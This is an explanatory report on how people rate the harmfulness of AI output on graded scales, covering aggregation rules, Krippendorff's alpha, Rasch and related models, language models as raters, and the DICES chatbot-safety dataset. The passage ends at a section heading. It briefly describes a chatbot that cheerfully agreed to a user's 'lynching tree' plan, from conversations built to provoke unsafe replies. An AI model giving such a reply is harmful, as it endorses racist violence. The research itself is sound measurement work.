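# Graded safety ratings of AI output from diverse raters: measuring disagreement and combining opinions

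## How safety is rated on a scale and how ratings are combined

Developers of AI systems ask people, called raters, to score how harmful the systems' outputs are, and they use the scores to train and test those systems. Each rater scores an item, which can be a prompt, a chatbot's reply, a whole conversation, an online comment, or a prompt together with the image a model made from it. Raters often disagree about the same item, and some of their disagreement is associated with gender, ethnicity, age, politics or religion. To get a single answer, a developer needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns several ratings of one item into a label, a score or a distribution. The choice of rule can affect the result, since two reasonable rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same ratings.

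### Where ratings enter an AI system

Safety ratings are used first as labels for training safety classifiers, which are models that decide whether a prompt or an output is unsafe, often as filters in user-facing systems. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that these labels can conflict. They treat combining them as a problem in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

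Ratings also shape the training of chatbots through reward models, which learn from human judgements to score outputs. Developers then use these scores to train another model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a graded version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each reply gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is one multiplied by the other. A severe breach of the written safety policy has a safety score of 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the reply is. A borderline breach with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, where a yes/no safety score would have given either 0.9 or 0. The penalty therefore grows with severity, meaning how harmful an item is, or how harmful people judge it to be.

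To evaluate new models against older ones, Yuan and colleagues had three to five outside reviewers score each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

Language models can also act as raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the items in *BeaverTails*, a dataset of safety labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how researchers collect and combine labels, finds that people increasingly check labels that a model has proposed. They tend to confirm plausible suggestions because disagreeing takes more effort. The recorded labels therefore miss some human disagreement.

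### Yes/no questions and ordinal scales

The simplest safety question is whether an item is safe, yes or no. It is quick to answer and matches the decision a filter has to make. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) argues that such answers carry too little detail to train a model on, because a mild insult and a bomb recipe can both be rated "unsafe". The usual alternative is an ordinal scale, a set of ordered options whose spacing is unknown. Mishra and colleagues use one that runs from 0 for "not harmful" to some top number for "completely harmful". On a scale from 0 to 4, a 4 is more harmful than a 2 but not necessarily twice as harmful, and a rater may see the step from 0 to 1 as far bigger than the step from 3 to 4. Many researchers treat the steps as equal anyway, but *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) treats such scales as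 ordinal because nothing guarantees equal distances.

In the OpenAI evaluation, a four-point scale showed larger differences between models than a yes/no measure did. Reviewers rated replies from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the researchers counted 2 or more as safe for the yes/no measure. In the controlled experiment, where two models differed only in their safety training, the new method scored 0.90 on the yes/no measure and the old one 0.87, but the share of replies rated 0 was a third lower under the new method. GPT-5 scored 0.90 on the yes/no measure and its predecessor o3 scored 0.85, but GPT-5's share of replies rated 0 was half that of o3.

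Fixed categories can also make a small difference between raters look large. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) re-examined HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts in which three raters labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, nobody chose "normal", so the raters disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Raters also highlighted the words behind their choice, and pairs who chose different labels often highlighted mostly the same words, sometimes exactly the same ones. This pattern is consistent with raters who understand a post the same way but draw the line between categories in different places, though with three raters per post the researchers could not rule out error.

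Muhumuza and colleagues recommend a graded scale, perhaps 1 to 5, and predict less disagreement at that boundary, but they did not test this. Two raters who differ over the word "hateful" might just as easily differ over whether to give a 3 or a 4. A developer could still see from those ratings that the disagreement was small.

A middle label on a five-level safety scale can record disagreement between classifiers rather than moderate harm. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.5 million training examples about images, requests and replies, with labels that run from "safe core" through "boundary uncertain" to "unsafe core". For requests and replies, the labels came from three existing safety classifiers. An item went to one end of the scale if all three agreed and to one of the three middle levels if they split. The order of the levels still carries information about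 risk, since people who compared items at least two levels apart picked the higher one as riskier 80.2% of the time and the lower one only about 6% of the time. For neighbouring levels, they picked the higher one 61.8% of the time.

Changing the number of points on a scale, or running the numbers from negative to positive, can also change how people rate the same thing. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* cites research in which scales with too many points made answers less consistent. The number of points also affects models that learn from the ratings, as the section on fine-tuning shows.

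Even on a well-designed scale, people have habits. A response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the item. *Validity of Three IRT Models* lists four main ones:

- extreme: choosing the ends of the scale
- midpoint: choosing the middle
- acquiescence: choosing the options that state agreement
- disacquiescence: choosing the options that state disagreement

The first two carry over directly to harm ratings. As *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* notes, a habit of choosing the midpoint shows up on a scale from 0 to 4 but cannot on one from 0 to 3, which has no midpoint. However, removing the midpoint forces raters who are really undecided to pick a side.

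Response styles are a particular problem when comparing groups. Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025), in *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, describe a study in which women used the ends of the scale more than men did, and this alone produced a false link between gender and leadership style. The same could happen with safety ratings. If two groups hold the same views but one uses the endpoints more, that group will give more 4s, and a developer who counts 4s will wrongly report a difference of opinion. Strictness, a rater's general tendency to give higher harm scores, causes a related problem. It raises all of a rater's scores, whereas an extreme response style raises high scores and lowers low ones. Statistical models, covered in the next section, can estimate strictness separately from severity.

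### Applying a policy or reporting a view

Whatever the scale, a developer has to decide whether raters should apply one written set of rules and set aside their own opinions, or report what they themselves think. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Policy raters are trained in a written safety policy and work prescriptively, while crowd raters are members of the public who give their personal views. Mishra and colleagues' framework allows both, with yes/no scores from policy raters and ordinal scores from the crowd.

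The main argument for prescriptive rating is consistency. A company that moderates content needs its filter to follow one policy, and training the filter on mixed opinions will not achieve this. Disagreement is also easy to interpret, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the developer can fix both. And if the company publishes its policy, people outside the company can read it and object to it.

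No guideline covers every item, so raters sometimes have to use their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues also warn that choosing one belief to write into the guidelines can leave out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. This exclusion is hard to spot afterwards because a group that never influenced the policy leaves no dissenting votes in the data.

Descriptive rating works more like a survey, and it can show where people really differ. Röttger and colleagues cite research across eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied strongly, while people in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Labels that only record whether an item broke a policy could not have shown this. But covering the range of opinion on a single item takes dozens or hundreds of raters from the right population, which quickly gets expensive. Sap and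 colleagues, whom they also cite, collected labels from 641 people on just 15 items. Most of the research on this subject also faces the problem that when raters are free to answer as they like, a careless answer looks the same as a sincere minority opinion.

To show how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second applied detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech. Average agreement was 73.9% in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. Raters given the short definition therefore agreed no more than raters giving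 their own opinion. The second group's high agreement shows that people can learn to apply the same rules, but not that the rules are good.

Raters do not always agree, even when they are shown the rule they are applying. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten raters per item saw the relevant rule and decided whether the item broke it. The majority matched the test's own label, which a language model had produced, on 82.7% of the replies, with 5–5 splits counted as mismatches.

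OpenAI uses both approaches in one project. Yuan and colleagues' automatic grader applied the company's policy when it labelled replies safe or unsafe, while their human reviewers relied on their own sense of risk without seeing the policy. In a separate study of public input, OpenAI had participants rank four possible replies by personal preference, then compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the company's written specification of how its models should behave. Collecting both kinds of judgement on the same items lets a developer see where a policy departs from public opinion, but not which of the two to follow.

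### Rules for combining ratings

In an invented example, ten raters in two groups of five score two items from 0 to 4. The first group gives item A scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the second gives it 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. Each group gives item B scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first group sees almost nothing wrong with item A, while the second finds it seriously harmful. Nearly everyone finds item B moderately harmful.

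The common rules for combining ratings are simple. The mode is the most frequent score. The median is the middle score when the ratings are in order, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of ratings. The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number. A developer can also use the share of raters who gave a certain score or higher, the highest group mean, or the full distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each score. Suppose a filter blocks anything that reaches 2 on the mode, median, mean or highest group mean, or anything that at least 30% of raters score 3 or higher.

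| Rule | Item A | Item B | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0 | 2 | B |
| Median | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| Mean | 1.8 | 1.8 | neither |
| Share scoring 3 or more | 40% | 0% | A |
| Highest group mean | 3.4 | 1.8 | A |
| Full distribution (scores 0 to 4) | 40%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 30% | 0%, 20%, 80%, 0%, 0% | no verdict without a further rule |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and moving them changes the verdicts. A cut-off of 1.5 on the mean blocks both items, and no cut-off on the mean can separate A from B because their means are identical. Turning each rating into a yes/no vote first does not help much either. If a rating of 2 or more counts as harmful, raters vote item B harmful by eight to two and tie 5–5 on item A.

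A second weakness of the mean is that it depends on the spacing between options, which raters on an ordinal scale don't specify. If the top option were numbered 8 instead of 4, the order of the options and every rater's choice would stay the same, but item A's mean would rise from 1.8 to 3.0 while item B's would not change. Neither item's mode nor its share of ratings at 3 or more would be affected.

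Taking the highest group mean protects a group that the others would outvote, but the result depends on few people. With five raters per group, one person who switches from 4 to 0 lowers the group's mean by 0.8. Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that one has a high mean by chance. This gets worse with intersectional groups, whose members share several attributes, such as ethnicity, age group and gender, because each group is smaller.

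If raters disagree mostly because of slips and inattention, combining their ratings removes error and the developer loses little. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some support for this view. Agreement between language models and people, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by 0.08 on average when each model's labels were compared with the majority vote of three people instead of with each person's labels in turn. A majority vote across models gave a similar gain of 0.07, and the paper takes this as a sign that part of the disagreement is individual variation. But a majority vote would also raise agreement if one rater in three held a steady and sincere minority view, since the vote removes that view as well. Munir and colleagues take the opposite view, that disagreement is a signal researchers have mistaken for noise. Neither view can be right about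 every dataset, and distinguishing error from sincere disagreement takes more information than three labels per item, such as repeated answers from the same rater or enough raters to compare groups.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Most studies of rater disagreement report it as a single number, often Krippendorff's alpha. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is how much raters differ when they score the same item, and expected disagreement is how much they would differ if scores were assigned to items by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that raters agree no more than they would if the same scores were randomly shuffled among the items. Alpha can fall below 0 when raters disagree systematically or when the sample is small.

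The correction for chance makes a big difference. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers give each of ten items a 0 or a 1 and match on six of them. Alpha is only 0.095, because 0 is by far the more common score and the observers would often match by chance.

Alpha suits safety ratings because it allows for missing scores, so each rater can see a different subset of the items. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 0 against a 4 counts for more than a 3 against a 4. In the ordinal version, the weight depends on how many of the raters' scores fall between the two options, so it doesn't assume equal steps. In Krippendorff's worked example, alpha is 0.743 when all mismatches count equally and 0.815 with ordinal weights, because many of the mismatches are small. Two studies may therefore report different alphas only because they chose different weights.

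A low alpha does not show why raters disagree. For items A and B above, treating the steps of the scale as equal for simplicity, alpha is about −0.06 across all ten raters, but about 0.78 within the first group and 0.57 within the second. Two items are far too few for a serious estimate, but they illustrate how pooling two fairly consistent groups can make the ratings look like noise.

### Three forms of pluralism

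A developer who decides that the disagreement is real and should influence how a model behaves can do this in more than one way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives, and defines three forms of pluralism.

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. If asked whether a joke about a religion is harmful, the model would describe the main views people hold and their reasons. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues allow top-down safety restrictions on that decision. They also see a risk of false balance, where a fringe opinion gets as much space as a common one. One remedy they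 suggest is to state how much support each view has.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that come close to this in safety work. They label content under a written policy that the user supplies, so a children's games site and a support forum for drug users could run the same classifier with different rules and get different labels for the same post. It is difficult to decide which perspectives to permit, and a model that adopts a social group's perspective may stereotype the group's members.

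Distributional pluralism is the closest of the three to the full distribution in the table. It means that a model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. A classifier of this kind would report that, for item A, 40% of people would choose 0 and 30% would choose 4. Developers can train towards this with soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each option instead of a single "correct" option. Researchers often use public opinion surveys to test chatbots for distributional pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used examples.

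For safety, this third form is much better suited to predicting judgements than to acting on them. If one person in ten in a population would explain how to make a weapon, a chatbot that copied that population would explain it one time in ten. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. They also point out that the developer must name a target population in advance, and they leave open which population that would be for a general-purpose system like ChatGPT.

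## A hate speech scale that separates harmful content from strict raters

When a rater gives an item a high harm rating, the item may be very harmful or the rater may be strict. Averaging only a few ratings per item does not solve this, because some items will happen to get strict raters. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) estimated the severity of about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit separately from the strictness of the raters. The scale runs from supportive speech about a group to calls for genocide.

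People wrote all of these comments, so the project has no findings about AI output. But its method works for any items that several raters score, including chatbot replies. Two studies from August 2026 use the method, one with language models as the raters and the other with claims from AI-written veterinary answers as the items.

### Ten questions about each comment

Kennedy and colleagues had raters answer up to ten questions about each comment instead of giving it a single overall score. Most questions had five options, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first was about the comment's overall sentiment. Raters then chose which groups the comment was about, such as a religion or a gender, before answering the other questions. If a comment was about no group, the rater skipped most of the questions.

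The table gives each question's estimated difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before raters choose the more hateful answers.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How negative is the comment's sentiment? | −2.62 |
| How disrespectful is it towards the group? | −2.26 |
| Does it attack or defend the group? | −1.10 |
| Does it insult the group? | −0.94 |
| Does it state that the group is inferior? | −0.51 |
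| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 |
| Does it humiliate the group? | 0.63 |
| Is it hate speech (yes, no or unclear)? | 0.86 |
| Does it call for violence against the group? | 2.22 |
| Does it call for killing a large part of the group? | 3.11 |

The order matches what the researchers expected. Because the questions cover different parts of the scale, they can separate comments that a single yes/no question would put in the same category. Raters' agreement on the hate speech question accounted for only 36% of the variance in the final scores.

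The scale makes coarser distinctions than its designers hoped, though. They had picked ten comments to represent each of eight levels of hatefulness. Average scores rose from level to level as planned, but they barely differed between hostility and dehumanisation, or between threats of violence and calls for genocide. Raters also had trouble telling neighbouring answers apart on several questions, so the researchers merged some options before the final analysis.

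### Linking raters through shared comments

The researchers recruited 11,143 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each rater received 20 ordinary comments and six from the hand-picked reference set. Four raters saw each ordinary comment, while each reference comment received 500 to 1,200 ratings. Hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so the researchers chose more comments that an early model had scored as likely to be hateful or supportive.

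Raters need to have some comments in common so that their strictness can be separated from the harmfulness of what they rated. Suppose one rater's scores average 3, another's average 1, and they share no comments. The first may be stricter or may have seen worse comments, and there is no way to tell which from their ratings alone. If both score the same comment, the difference between their scores is evidence about strictness. They can also be compared indirectly, through a third rater who shares comments with both. In this project, all raters and comments belonged to one connected network, in which any two were at most six links apart and 3.6 on average.

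### The many-facet Rasch model

Kennedy and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model to turn the answers into scores. The facets are the things that influence an answer, which here are the comment, the question and the rater. The model puts all three on one scale.

It works with odds, in this case the probability that a rater picks a certain score divided by the probability that the rater picks the score just below it. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0 when the two scores are equally likely. In the terms used here, the model is:

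log-odds of the higher of two adjacent scores = severity + strictness − threshold

The threshold between two scores is the severity at which a rater of average strictness is equally likely to pick either one. It depends on the question and the pair of scores.

For example, a comment might have a severity of 0.5, and the step between two adjacent scores a threshold of 1.0. For a lenient rater with a strictness of −1, the log-odds of choosing the higher of those two scores over the lower are 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, which is a probability of 18%. For a strict rater with a strictness of +1, they are 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, or 62%. The two raters differ only in how severe a comment must be before they give it a higher score.

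The papers write the equation with different signs, as log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ. The comment's severity is θ. The threshold is δ + τₖ, where δ is the question's difficulty and τₖ is the extra hurdle for that step. The rater's term, α, is subtracted, so strictness as defined here is −α. The papers call α the rater's "severity", a word from exam marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) states that a rater with a higher α is less likely to label comments hateful. The strictness figures below have the sign reversed, so higher always means stricter.

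The model is useful because a rater's strictness cancels out when we compare two comments. If one comment has a severity of 2 and another 1, the log-odds differ by 1 for every rater, strict or lenient. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that each rater needs to be consistent but raters don't need to agree, since a strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers about the same comment. This differs from treating a low Krippendorff's alpha as a sign of bad data.

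Once every comment had a score, the researchers trained language models to predict it from the text alone. Their best models' predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.84. Google's Perspective toxicity classifier, rescaled to fit, reached 0.66, although Google had not built it to predict this scale.

### What the 94% reliability figures mean

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for both comments and raters. In a Rasch analysis, reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences rather than estimation error. A reliability of 0.94 does not mean that raters agreed 94% of the time or that 94% of the scores are right.

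For comments, the other 6% of the variance is error. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the typical error is roughly half a point. That is small compared with the distance between a supportive comment and a violent one, but larger than the gap between the paper's examples of a biased comment (0.90) and a hostile one (1.18). A gap that small therefore means little for ordinary comments with four raters each.

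For raters, a reliability of 0.94 means that they really differ in strictness and that the study measured those differences well. If everyone had been equally strict, the figure would have been close to 0. A high value is therefore evidence of disagreement, unlike a high Krippendorff's alpha, which indicates agreement.

Both figures probably look somewhat better than they should. The model treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as independent, but someone who dislikes a comment may answer all ten questions more harshly. Kennedy and colleagues planned to adopt a model that allows for this. They had also removed 31.6% of the raters, leaving 7,619. Some had answered too erratically or too predictably to fit the model, and others had rarely noticed that a comment was about a group. The researchers also removed people for reasons such as taking a suspicious amount of time, being outside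 the United States or having extreme estimated strictness, even though the method is meant to adjust for strictness.

### Graded response and cumulative link models

A Rasch model compares each score with the one just below it. Two other common models for ordinal ratings compare "this score or higher" with "anything lower". They also make different assumptions about thresholds and raters.

| Model | Thresholds | Raters |
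|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch | Can come out in any order; the same for all raters in the basic version | Each has an estimated strictness, and all respond equally sharply to severity |
| Graded response | Always in order; each question has its own | No separate rater term in the basic version |
| Cumulative link mixed | Always in order; usually the same for all raters | Strictness varies around an average, and the model estimates how widely |

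The graded response model gives each question a slope, which measures how sharply the answers respond to severity. If researchers treat each rater as a question, every rater gets a slope and a set of thresholds. A rater who answers almost at random then has a slope near 0 and little influence on the scores. Kennedy and colleagues rejected this model because unequal slopes make the curves for different questions cross. One question can then be easier than another for mild comments but harder for severe ones, so the questions have no single order of difficulty. But raters may well differ in how sharply they respond, and a Rasch model has no term for this, so the differences appear as poor fit. Sachdeva and Boudol defend the choice of a Rasch model, arguing that poor fit is information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured, not a reason to adjust the model.

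The cumulative link mixed model is a form of regression that suits questions about groups, because it can include a term for gender or age while allowing for how strict each rater is and how severe each item is. A rater with few ratings gets a strictness estimate close to the average, so a handful of high scores doesn't make someone look extremely strict.

Results from this model usually take the form of a cumulative odds ratio, which is the odds that one group gives a certain score or higher divided by the same odds for another group. Suppose women give an item a 3 or higher 40% of the time and men do so 25% of the time. The odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 for women and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 for men, so the ratio is 2. In a mixed model, the ratio compares a woman and a man who are equally strict relative to their own groups, and it is usually further from 1 than a ratio calculated from raw percentages.

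The standard version assumes that the ratio is the same at every cut-off. Suppose women's odds are twice men's. If 60% of men give the item a 1 or higher, their odds are 1.5, so women's odds must be 3, which means 75% of women give it a 1 or higher. A group that uses both ends of the scale more often breaks this assumption, because its ratio would be above 1 at the top cut-off and below 1 at the bottom one. A single ratio would not show this pattern.

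Odds ratios from Rasch models are not comparable with cumulative odds ratios. Suppose one rater chooses each score from 0 to 4 equally often, and a second rater has twice the first's odds of choosing the higher of any two adjacent scores. The cumulative odds ratio between them is then between 4.3 and 7.5, depending on the cut-off, so reading the Rasch odds ratio of 2 as a cumulative one would badly underestimate the difference.

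Later sections cover multilevel models of chatbot ratings, a regression on German and US ratings, and a way to compare rater groups without assuming this kind of model.

### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to rate content, but the models may not use a scale as people do. Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, the same ten questions about comments from the hate speech project. They fixed the severity of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how strict each model was on that scale.

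All nine models were stricter than the median human rater. On 70 reference comments, their strictness ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 to 1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be less strict (the correlation between strictness and a general capability index was −0.52).

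A developer could estimate a model's overall strictness once and subtract it, but the study found several other differences between models and people that this would not correct. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the hate speech question than their overall strictness predicted, but they were generally less likely to rate a comment as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide. One comment described violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models rated it as a call for violence, but 75% of people also rated it as a call for genocide, compared with 11% of models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models interpret the most severe questions more literally than people do.

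A model's strictness also depended on the group a comment targeted. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, the model's answers differed significantly from what the rest of its answers predicted. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily when the target was Muslims, and most did so less readily when the target was gay people.

When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, four of the nine models became significantly less strict. Their odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. These four models had the lowest capability scores.

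The Rasch analysis also showed a problem that the agreement measure did not show. On the question about violence, the nine models agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one answer is never the most likely choice, however mild or severe the comment, so the models were not using the five options as five steps. Human raters had not used the options as five steps on the genocide question either, and the hate speech project eventually reduced that question to two options.

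Even so, the models ranked the comments much as people did. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, its ranking of 5,990 comments had a correlation of 0.92 with the human one. Replacing human raters with language models on this task therefore risks errors mainly in cut-offs and comparisons between target groups, and less in the overall ranking.

### Harm potential in AI-written veterinary answers

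*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys et al., 2026) applies a Rasch model to AI-written text. The researchers had six language models answer 67 veterinary questions and split a sample of the answers into 4,068 claims. The 18 raters were 12 students or recent graduates and six practitioners with at least three years' experience, and 15 of them rated harm. Three people rated each claim, including at least one practitioner. PrimVeterinary, a company that runs a veterinary question-answering system and employs two of the researchers, paid for the ratings.

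Raters scored each claim from 1 to 5 for how much harm could follow if the claim was wrong and a vet acted on it. Under the written guidelines, a drug dose is a 5 and the meaning of an abbreviation is a 1. A correct claim can therefore have a high score, so the scale doesn't measure whether the AI's answer is harmful.

Despite the detailed guidelines, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.467. Kartáč and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how people used the scale. Their model gives each rater a separate threshold for every step of the scale, so the log-odds at each step are the claim's severity minus that rater's threshold. Separate thresholds can represent someone who readily gives a 3 but almost never a 5, which a single strictness score per rater cannot.

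The model can also combine the raters' scores for each claim. It estimates where each claim lies on the scale, averages the raters' thresholds, and calculates the mean score that a rater with those average thresholds would give. Two claims with the same three raw scores can get different combined scores if one had stricter raters.

The reliability was 0.99 for raters but only 0.76 for claims, below the 0.94 for comments in the hate speech project. One likely reason is that each claim has only three ratings, while four raters answering up to ten questions provide as many as 40 answers about a comment. The raters' thresholds are easy to estimate because each person scored hundreds of claims. A developer who wants precise scores for individual items needs more than three ratings of each one, even with a good model.

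Kartáč and colleagues also checked how closely each rater's scores matched the model's predictions. All the raters were within the usual limits, including a practitioner whose scores agreed poorly with those of several others. The researchers conclude that the raters differ systematically and not because they score inconsistently. That is plausible, but the test is not demanding. Someone who ranks the claims differently is harder to spot because each rater has four thresholds that can adapt to their habits, and each rater's own score is a third of the evidence about where a claim lies.

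Language models scored the same claims, and the scores from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a correlation of 0.76 with the adjusted human scores. Kartáč and colleagues found that language models were generally stricter than the experts, as Sachdeva and Boudol found for hate speech. People mostly gave scores from 2 to 4, while the stronger language models gave 4 more often than any other score.

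### Raters who order harms differently

The Rasch models that produced these scores assume one correct order of severity. Raters can be stricter than others or have unusual thresholds, but every rater must be more likely to give a high score to a more severe comment than to a less severe one. The models therefore cannot represent a rater who sincerely disagrees about which of two comments is worse.

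The usual check on raters treats such a person as a source of error. It divides the squared gaps between a rater's answers and the model's predictions by the squared gaps expected from chance alone, so a rater who fits the model scores about 1. Suppose the model gives a rater an 80% chance of answering yes to a question about one comment and a 20% chance for a milder one. A rater who says no to the first and yes to the second scores 4, while one who answers at random would average about 2.1. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters who scored above 1.9, so a person with consistently opposite views would fail the check by a wider margin than someone who wasn't reading the comments.

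Few people disagree with the majority about everything. If a rater reversed the order on only four of 26 such comments and otherwise fitted the model, the score would average about 1.5 and the rater would stay in the data. The model would treat those four answers as noise. They would shift the comments' scores slightly, and nobody looking at the scores could tell that a particular point of view had caused the change.

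*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and von Vacano, 2022) found that raters in the hate speech project were more likely to see hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. A single strictness figure per rater cannot represent this, because a Black rater and a white rater might be equally strict on average and still rank a comment about Black people and a comment about white people in opposite orders.

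Researchers can add a term to the model for each combination of rater group and target group, much as Sachdeva and Boudol did for language models. They can then estimate how much the groups differ, instead of seeing those differences as misfit. This only works for differences the researchers thought to look for, and it needs enough ratings in every combination. With a model that has several dimensions, researchers can give each comment more than one severity score and look for groups of raters in the data, but the developer then has to decide what the dimensions mean and which one a filter should use.

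It would also help to examine misfitting raters before removing them. Careless people should make scattered errors, while people who share a point of view should depart from the predictions on the same comments and in the same direction. Kennedy and colleagues don't break down the removed raters by ethnicity, age or politics, although they collected this information. They also checked whether raters noticed which comments were about a group, and every rater saw at least six that clearly were. Failing this check is a safer reason to exclude someone, because recognising that a comment is about a group depends much less on a person's opinions than judging how hateful it is.

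## The DICES chatbot conversations and agreement within groups

The hate speech project had four raters for each ordinary comment, which is enough to estimate a comment's severity but too few to tell whether Black and white raters, for example, see it differently. The DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has far fewer items but many more raters for each. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected more than 100 ratings for each of 350 chatbot conversations and 60 to 70 for each of another 990.

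In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters, so a majority vote among the white raters would not have flagged it. But a gap this large would occur by chance in a few of 350 conversations, so evidence about groups has to come from all the conversations together.

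### Conversations, raters and questions

All the conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot, LaMDA, into giving an unsafe answer. Each has at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123, all in the US |
| Raters removed as unreliable | 13 | 19 |
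| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Expert safety label | none | every conversation |
| Expert grade for degree of harm | a sample of 400 | every conversation |

Most of the research uses DICES-350, where every rater saw every conversation. The 104 remaining raters were 57 women and 47 men. By ethnicity, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latine (a gender-neutral form of Latino), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Gen Z. Intersectional groups were much smaller, with only nine white men and nine Asian women.

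The safety questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of safety policy, and raters answered each one "yes", "no" or "unsure". A rater's overall rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer was "no". Just over 60% of the overall ratings in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

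This rule makes the overall rating sensitive to mistakes. If a rater had an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of 16 questions, they would rate a harmless conversation unsafe 28% of the time. The rule also hides some disagreement, because two raters count as agreeing when one objects to bias and the other to medical misinformation.

In DICES, members of the research team graded the degree of harm in conversations on an ordinal scale of benign, debatable, moderate and extreme. The raters' answers don't form such a scale, but Homan and colleagues treat the overall ratings as ordinal, with 0 for "safe", 1 for "unsure" and 2 for "unsafe". That makes sense if "unsure" means "possibly unsafe", but less so if it means that the rater didn't understand the topic.

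Each conversation in DICES-350 also has an expert safety label. A trust and safety specialist labelled it as safe or unsafe, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations, mostly because the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" (30% of all conversations). Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) compare the two sets of labels in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* and point out that ideas of safety vary with people's identity, with public opinion and with how they interpret laws and regulations.

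### A multilevel model of who says "unsafe"

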